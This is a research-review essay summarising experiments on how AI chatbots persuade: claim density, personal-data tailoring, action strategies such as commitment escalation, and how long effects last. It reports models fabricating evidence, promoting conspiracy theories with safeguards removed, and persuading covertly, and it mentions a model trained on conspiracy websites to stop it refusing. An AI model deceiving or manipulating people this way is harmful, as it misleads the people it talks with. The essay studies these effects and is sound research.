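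This technique made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model's persuasive effect rose from roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, according to the 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Someone who wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need the largest ones, and can avoid the safeguards their developers impose. The reward model helped commercial models much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

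Training models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not make them detectably more persuasive. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 835 people read texts on ten political questions, found that training a small Llama model on persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments did not increase the effect further.

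The two studies are hard to compare. Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts, so there was no live conversation in which to choose the best reply. They also first trained their model on conspiracy websites so it wouldn't refuse requests, which may have left more room for good examples to improve it. In their experiment, even GPT-4 persuaded no better than a neutral text.

### Counting the claims

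In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, the instructions that produced the most claims also tended to persuade best. Each extra claim was associated with an average of 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the combinations of model, instructions and training, and for 75% among commercial models. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25.

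The reward model added only about 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.3 pp gain. Unless the first few claims in a conversation matter far more than later ones, the reward model was also selecting for something else, such as more relevant claims or better answers to objections.

Newer models seem to make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the 2025 experiments and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the study did not test old and new models side by side.

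### Slowing the AI to human speed

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested more directly whether AI's advantage comes from how much it writes by limiting it to human speed and message length. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

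Conversations with the slower AI lasted almost exactly as many turns, so shorter conversations do not explain the result. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them were only 6 or 7 points lower.

The software randomly assigned people to the fast or slow AI, so the restriction must have caused the drop in persuasion. The missing claims are a less certain cause, because the messages also became shorter and slower. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments.

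The debaters' results also fit the theory imperfectly. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that coached debaters made four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive. Perhaps its claims were less well chosen, or the long waits irritated people.

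Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two 2026 studies, the average effect closely tracked the average number of claims. A line fitted to the 13 averages accounted for 89% of the differences in effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim seems to help less than the one before.

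Thirteen group averages cannot prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, however well they fit a line. The researchers randomly assigned participants to persuaders, but they did not vary the number of claims independently of the persuaders' other traits. Groups that made more claims also tended to write more and reply faster, and any of these differences could produce a similar line. Averages can also hide the pattern within each group. For example, persuaders might offer more evidence to stubborn listeners, so the people who heard the most claims could be the ones who changed their minds least.

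Further analyses make the theory more plausible. The fit was about as close among human persuaders alone and among AI persuaders alone, so it does not merely reflect a difference between the two groups. In individual conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance.

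### How more claims could change minds

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making many claims might persuade people. Each claim may add a little to the total effect. Or most claims may do nothing, but a persuader who makes many of them is more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. If one well-chosen claim is enough, a human who knows the listener could be as persuasive as the AI without writing as quickly. If people respond to the number of claims, irrelevant or false ones could work as well as good ones.

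*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some evidence on why AI conversations persuade. The researchers removed one feature at a time from conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the studies the paper cites from the Canadian and Polish elections, AI chatbots also became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts.

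The amount of evidence mattered less. When the researchers asked the AI to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2 per conversation. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 percentage points per claim, this should have reduced the effect by roughly 2.6 points. Instead, the effect was about 2.7 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. This counts against the idea that each claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion, although a rate based on opinions about British policy may not apply to American conspiracy beliefs.

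The result fits better with the idea that a few relevant claims produce most of the persuasion. Participants had already explained why they believed the theory, so the AI could answer those reasons directly. This explanation also fits Walter's experiment, where the chatbot, the human persuaders and the text all used the same arguments and tied. But nobody has yet ruled out that people respond to the number of claims itself. That would take an experiment that keeps the number constant and varies how relevant the claims are.

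*Just the Facts* also suggests that conversation is less essential than the 2025 experiments imply. A single message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to about 100%. By that estimate, the conversation was about 27% more effective than the message, compared with 41% and 52% in the 2025 experiments. The difference may be partly because the message replied to what the participant had written, which gave it some of the advantages of a conversation.

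### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software scored 81% of the models' claims above 50 out of 100, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by only about 2 percentage points.

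The most persuasive AI conversations also contained more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the most persuasive combinations of AI model, instructions and training. Conversations using these combinations had an average effect of 15.9 pp, against 9.4 pp across all conversations. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven false claims per conversation. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

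The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute that worked on the research, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. In line with this, after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that false claims made a conversation more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

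False claims did not seem to hurt persuasion either. In the 2026 studies, the total number of claims predicted a group's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Listeners barely noticed false claims, as the correlation between the share of claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who heard more false claims also felt they had learned more, as did people who heard more true claims.

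An AI can be both persuasive and accurate. Some of the models in the 2026 studies were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. But if listeners cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, they will not push persuaders towards honesty, and accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

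Mercier argues that people are good at checking what others tell them, which suggests that people should be harder to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the one that required true claims.

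The table shows how far the average participant moved in the direction the AI was arguing.

| AI persuader | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
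| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it, with or without its usual safeguards. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting the theories, and Gemini was better at countering them. Gemini and Grok made far more false claims than Claude but were no more persuasive, which again suggests that false claims are not especially persuasive in themselves.

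The truth had one advantage in the first experiment, which was that it produced more large changes in belief. The AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Arguing for a theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

Requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but barely affected its ability to counter them. The experiment was exploratory, and the comparison with ordinary GPT-4o relies on a separately recruited group. Within the experiment, though, the researchers assigned people at random, and arguing against a theory was clearly more effective than arguing for it.

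Part of the reduction came from the model failing to follow its instructions. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not really argue for the conspiracy and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model tried to promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size.

A persuader can mislead people without saying anything false. A chatbot could truthfully say that a government once ran secret medical experiments and leave the listener to conclude that it is running them now. Checking each claim separately would miss this. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard GPT-4o, promotion raised belief by 11.5 points.

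Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, with its standard safeguards, had tried to promote the theory 97% of the time. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but won't necessarily do so.

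Costello and colleagues also tested whether a correction could undo the AI's influence. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a belief, they told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a new AI then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it ended up 3.2 points below its starting level.

The corrections worked under very favourable conditions. They came within minutes, and the correcting AI had read the whole conversation and the persuader's instructions. Outside an experiment, a correction might come weeks later and address only the most common falsehood, if it reaches the person at all.

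People were also more careful about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may therefore spread a falsehood less than the change in their private beliefs would suggest.

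Evidence from questions with known answers is mixed on whether people are easier to persuade of the right answer than a wrong one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss physics, probability and other reasoning questions with an adviser. In one experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one, but the difference between its two rates could be due to chance.

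In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser discussed four questions with each person and then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth, which the person had confidently answered correctly. Among participants who were told the right answer after every question, 67% followed the wrong advice if the AI had been right all four times before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Participants who weren't told the answers did not learn to distrust an AI that had misled them. Of these, 48% followed the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% followed the one that had always been right, a difference that could be chance.

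## Content tailored to the person

In most of the experiments so far, the AI began knowing little or nothing about the person it was trying to persuade. Many people fear that it would do much better with personal data, a fear that predates chatbots. After the 2016 American election, news spread that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political messages at particular voters, as MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* recounts. A language model could make this practice, known as microtargeting, much cheaper by writing a separate message for every voter.

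### Three kinds of tailoring

"Tailoring" can mean three different things. One is choosing which of several advertisements to show each group. A campaign for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to every adult, might show Republicans an advertisement about cutting welfare bureaucracy and Democrats one about child poverty. The campaign only needs to know which group a voter belongs to.

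It could also have a language model write a new message based on a person's profile. For a religious 58-year-old delivery driver in Ohio, the model might describe a man whose van breaks down the week before rent is due. This is personalisation in the usual sense, and it relies on the model correctly guessing what such a driver cares about.

In a conversation, the model can find out what a person's objection is instead of guessing. If the driver says that a basic income would make people stop working, the model can tell him what happened to employment in trials. It needs no data about him in advance, and it might give the same answer to a retired teacher with the same objection.

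In 2022, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested ways of choosing which ready-made advertisement to show each person, using videos about a basic income and an immigration bill. They showed videos to more than 23,000 people to learn which ones worked on whom, then compared strategies for choosing a video on another 5,000. According to MIT News, choosing the video by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best video overall. Using more attributes, up to four, brought no further gain. The advantage of targeting differed a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

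### A debater that knew six facts

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for AI personalisation. In the study, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Software assigned each person a side at random. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

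When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such facts (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Humans who received the facts did no better than humans who didn't, though they had very little time to use them.

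An 81% increase in the odds of persuasion means a smaller increase in the chance of persuasion. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30 in 100 people end up agreeing with a human opponent. The odds are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to a chance of 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 44 in 100. That is a rise of about 14 percentage points, a relative increase of a little under half, whereas an 81% higher chance would be 54 in 100.

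Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time. Gizmodo reported this as the AI being "64.4% more persuasive", but two equally persuasive debaters would each score 50% on this measure.

In a simpler analysis, the personalised GPT-4 moved people 0.36 steps further towards its view on the five-point scale than human opponents did, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this difference arose because people who debated a human tended to move away from their opponent's view. Arguing for a side, even one assigned by software, can strengthen belief in it. The personalised GPT-4 was the only kind of opponent that overcame this tendency.

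It is less clear that the personal facts were responsible. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with them, but this rested on a calculation error. In their September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi and colleagues put the odds 48.7% higher with the personal facts, with a 95% interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The 150 debates of each kind were too few to tell whether the personal facts helped a great deal or not at all. GPT-4 also wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so picking the right argument may have mattered more than it would in a long conversation full of facts.

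### Tailored messages against generic ones

A larger experiment had already found no benefit from tailoring. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues to 8,587 Americans in July 2023. Most got a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Others got a generic message or, as a check, one tailored to false information.

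The generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the falsely tailored ones by 3.1. Across all issues, the gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on two issues the generic message was clearly better. It moved opinion on sanctions against China by 11.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the tailored one. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no detectable difference.

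*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring and conversation together in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever view the participant already held. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on about a dozen facts about them, such as income, religion and party. In two further groups, GPT-4 had the same facts and held a six-turn conversation, either arguing directly or asking questions that might lead people to persuade themselves.

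Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The questioning approach was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

The result for conversation seems to conflict with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, a gain of that size adds only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5. Their conversations were also short, and they told GPT-4 to argue as citizens ordinarily do, which probably produced fewer checkable claims.

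The two teams largely agree on personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation: giving the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, training models on conversations that included personal data, and letting a reward model use such data when choosing replies. The last two methods added nine items, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. On average, personalisation increased the effect by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is real, but the gain is tiny compared with the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points.

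*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations rather than opinions. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set contained a generic post, one for the reader's own group and one for a very different group. The groups combined age, gender, politics and religiosity, so one post might address young, left-leaning, non-religious women.

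GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than human-written ones in both experiments. Personalised posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, which had 658 participants. In the second, which had 642, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. In the first, the writers were students trained in behavioural science who wrote for many different groups. But the AI posts were the same in both experiments, and the gain from tailoring did not differ detectably between AI and human posts. The explanation therefore applies only to the human posts, and much of the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

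Readers also rated how persuasive the posts were, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 4.94, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. The lower score for wrongly tailored posts shows that the model had clearly adapted its writing to the audience, but readers found correctly tailored posts no more persuasive than generic ones. A study that compared only correct and wrong tailoring would have made personalisation look useful.

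The table shows how much tailoring added compared with a generic version. The donation figures combine AI and human posts.

| Experiment | Format | What the writer knew | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 200-word message | One to nine demographic and political facts | −1.4 pp (could be chance) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single message | About a dozen such facts | No clear difference |
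| Salvi and colleagues | Ten-minute debate | Six such facts | 48.7% higher odds (could be chance) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more items | 0.43 pp |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Social media post | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | No clear difference |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Social media post | The same | 2.6% of a ten-cent bonus |

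### Why personal data added so little

The data may have been too limited for tailoring to work. Teeny and Matz, who study psychological targeting, objected to Hackenburg and Margetts that simple demographics were bound to fail where rich psychological profiles might succeed. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data, whereas psychological profiles are much harder to get.

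*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes this effect as small for any one person. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that telling readers an advertisement was targeted did not remove the advantage. It is premature to say whether personality or demographic data work better, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, because studies of the two differ in so many other ways.

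More data of the same kind do not seem to make tailored messages more persuasive. Tappin and colleagues found no gain from tailoring to extra attributes, and neither did Hackenburg and Margetts. Even tailoring to people's own written reasons for their views, which reveal far more about them than their age does, added less than a point of persuasion in the 2025 experiments.

Another explanation is that one good argument suits most people. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each text, the summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had tailored the presentation much more than the argument. Suppose the best argument for a basic income moves most people by 6 points and the second best moves them by 4. A model that switches to the second because of a reader's profile will usually lose 2 points, unless it knows this reader is an exception.

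Hackenburg and Margetts doubt that GPT-4 knew enough about the people it was writing for. It may misjudge what a group believes, or treat all Democrats as one type and write in a way they find stereotyped. Tappin and colleagues did better by choosing advertisements according to what had already worked on similar people. Their result suggests that people differ enough for matching to help sometimes, but that having a model guess from a profile is a poor way to do it.

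In a conversation, answering objections may already provide most of the benefit of tailoring. Both the personalised and the ordinary models in the 2025 experiments could read what the participant typed. If the driver in Ohio says that a basic income would make people lazy, a model can answer that objection without his profile. This would explain why a profile adds so little in conversation, but not why it fails in a single message, where the reader cannot reply. Most plausibly, a strong general argument is hard to beat in a single message, and live replies make a profile nearly redundant in a conversation. Researchers could test the explanation for conversations by having an AI answer another participant's objections instead of the listener's own.

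### What the AI did not know

All these models were given facts that would fit on a short questionnaire. None had access to years of someone's private messages, or to the fact that the person was in debt, recently bereaved or struggling with alcohol. A persuader who knew that the driver had gambled away his savings could frighten or tempt him in ways that his age and job do not suggest. The small effects of demographic data are weak evidence of how much this kind of knowledge would help, and an experiment that exploited it would be hard to justify ethically.

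Researchers have begun to study other kinds of data. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines personal advice from models that remember past chats, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) concerns an AI that adapts to a person's bodily signals without telling them. Newer models may also use an ordinary profile better than the models in the table, which all date from spring 2025 or earlier.

Tailoring might also help a message get noticed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which people were more likely to pay attention to a message when it was set in a context familiar to them. In these persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to take part and showed them the persuasive content whether or not it was tailored. On a crowded phone screen, the driver might scroll past a general post about a basic income but stop at one about delivery work in his own town. The tailored post would then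 persuade more people even if it were no more convincing to those who read it.

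## From opinions to actions, and how long the change lasts

Nearly every effect so far has been a change in a rating people gave minutes after a conversation. Campaigns and charities usually want people to vote, sign or pay, sometimes months later. How much AI persuasion matters to a society therefore depends on what people do afterwards and how long they stay persuaded.

### Why a new rating may not become an act

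Giving away money or time requires a sacrifice, unlike changing a rating. Caffier and colleagues contrast it with the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude. Many acts are also all or nothing. Suppose people sign a petition only if their support for it is above 70 out of 100. Someone who moves from 68 to 72 will now sign, but someone who moves from 30 to 50 still won't, despite the larger shift. A large average shift among opponents could therefore produce very few signatures.

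A persuader can also get people to sign a petition without changing their opinions. Many people support a cause but do nothing about it, because nobody has asked them or because they doubt that one more name would matter. Others may sign out of politeness or to end the conversation.

### Signing real petitions

Much of the British team that ran the charity contest described below had earlier run two experiments with real petitions, in September 2025 and March 2026. The experiments involved 14,779 people, some of whom took part in both. The petitions included one to end the suffering of mother pigs and one to oppose facial recognition. Each person rated their support for one petition on a seven-point scale, discussed it with an AI for two to ten rounds of messages, and rated their support again. A window then opened where they could sign by entering their name and email address, which were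 sent to the petition's website.

People in the control group saw the same window after chatting about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The persuading models had instructions not to reveal their goal, so the persuasion was covert.

The AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, describes this as a rise from about 21% to about 40%. Roughly half of those who signed after talking with a persuasive AI would therefore have signed anyway, and about six in ten of those who talked with one did not sign. That is still a large effect for about ten minutes of typing, especially since signing meant giving a name and address. But the form appeared as soon as the conversation ended, and outside an experiment some people would put off signing and forget.

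The researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so knowing which conversations shifted opinion most does not help to predict which will produce the most action. A ranking of AI models by how far they move ratings could therefore be a poor guide to which would be best at raising money or getting out the vote. These effects are differences between groups, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

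Filling a conversation with facts is the best known way for an AI to change opinions, but it did not explain the effects on behaviour. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies for getting people to act.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
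| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Ask the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings that make the cause look important and urgent |
| Impact information | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results |
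| Combined | Choose freely among all of these |

All eight strategies did better than the one that had worked best on opinions, and they differed little from one another. Two of the eight rely on facts, so this doesn't show that facts are useless. The second experiment had no group with the older strategy, so the comparison seems to be with the first experiment, which used a partly different set of models and petitions. And if the eight strategies had similar effects, a correlation with attitudes would be hard to detect.

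Some of these strategies are closer to manipulation than others. Telling people what a petition has achieved gives them a reason to sign, whereas commitment escalation relies on their wish to be consistent and could get a signature from someone who still thinks the case is weak.

### Raising money against professionals

For the charity contest, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They chose the same charity for the experiment so that the canvassers would be familiar with it. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier studies. The researchers instructed it to explain what individual donations achieve. Conversations typically lasted ten minutes, after which each of the 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

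People who had talked with Claude gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). Claude's effect was about three times as large, but the canvassers' effect is too uncertain for that ratio to mean much. The 14.7 pence difference between the two is more certain (11.3 to 18.1).

Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more each. Most of its lead therefore came from larger gifts.

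Participants also rated their partner on seven of the strategies, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on every one. Its biggest lead was on helping people plan their donation, although it had been instructed to explain what donations achieve. Claude may have used several strategies at once. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who have just decided to give may also judge everything their partner said more favourably.

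The donors had very little at stake. At the study's pay of about £12 an hour, £1 was five minutes' earnings, and it was a bonus from the researchers, not money from their savings. AppcoUK's fundraising for Save the Children had brought in about £36.50 per donor. Persuading a stranger to give that much may take skills, such as winning their trust, that hardly matter when they can lose at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say the results may differ for votes or for large and regular gifts.

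### Five to ten months later

Some persuasion does not need to last. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor loses interest by the next morning. But a party that talks to voters in March about a November election needs the effect to last eight months.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. Of those who had discussed government policies, 2,782 rated the same stances again, five to ten months after the conversation. The researchers again compared them with the control group. The table covers only conversations with both ratings.

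| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) | 95% interval for the later effect | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The share of AI's effect that lasted is the later effect divided by the immediate one, 1.9 ÷ 12.9, or about 15%. (The reported figure is 14%, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers.) The data are too imprecise to show that AI persuasion is more durable than human persuasion. Based on the intervals for the later effects, the share retained could be from about 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for humans.

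In the data, AI persuasion did not fade noticeably faster. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect it to, since opinions formed without much thought tend not to last, and the AI's long, rapid messages left little time for thought. Because the effect lasted, it is also less likely that participants had only been answering carelessly or telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

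An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is larger than that of campaign advertisements, which Coppock and colleagues found moved a candidate's favourability by 1.2 points immediately after viewing. This may be partly because opinions on policies are easier to change than opinions of presidential candidates.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they published no plan for it in advance. Just over two thirds of the participants came back. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers corrected for the participants who did not return.

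The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the charity contest, when participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), and neither group differed detectably from the control group.

### Why the follow-ups do not form one decay curve

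In other political experiments with earlier follow-ups, more of the effect remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after one month in their 2025 experiments, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. In the election experiments of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third remained after more than a month.

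Doubts about conspiracy theories seem to last longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran an experiment with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. An AI argued against the theory with some of them and discussed a neutral topic with the rest. The arguments reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months, according to Caffier and colleagues. The reduction is relative, so a belief rated at 80 out of 100 would typically have fallen to 64.

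Participants first described their evidence for the theory, so the AI could answer each person's own reasons for believing it. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* later used the same procedure. Someone who has lost their main reason for believing a theory may have little to rebuild the belief with, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration in the news. This is only a guess, and the political experiments differed in many other ways.

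Some smaller studies found little or no fading after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment in which a reflective conversation with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.41 SD, and it was virtually the same 14 days later. But the margin of error was wide enough that nearly half of the effect could have faded.

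*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger shift two weeks after the chat than straight after it. Its index of how far people's moral judgements had moved towards the chatbot's position rose from 0.087 to 0.158. The index for a neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between them grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 participants, that increase could easily be due to chance.

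In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one chatbot favoured following moral rules and another favoured doing whatever has the best consequences. After two weeks, users' shift towards rules had partly worn off, while the shift towards consequences had not detectably changed. Each group had only about 60 people.

If these results are put in order of time, the political ones seem to trace a curve, with about 40% of the effect left after one month and 15% after ten. But no constant rate of fading fits both figures. If 40% survived each month, the share left after ten months would be

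0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

Under the same assumption, if 15% of the change remained after ten months, about 83% would have remained after one month, twice what the 2025 experiments found. Perhaps the change fades quickly at first and then levels off. Or perhaps the later conversations were more memorable, since they used newer models and lasted 14 minutes instead of nine. The existing data cannot separate these explanations, because the two experiments differed in their models, issues and participants, and each asked people again only once. The ten-month figure also includes people whose conversation was only five months earlier.

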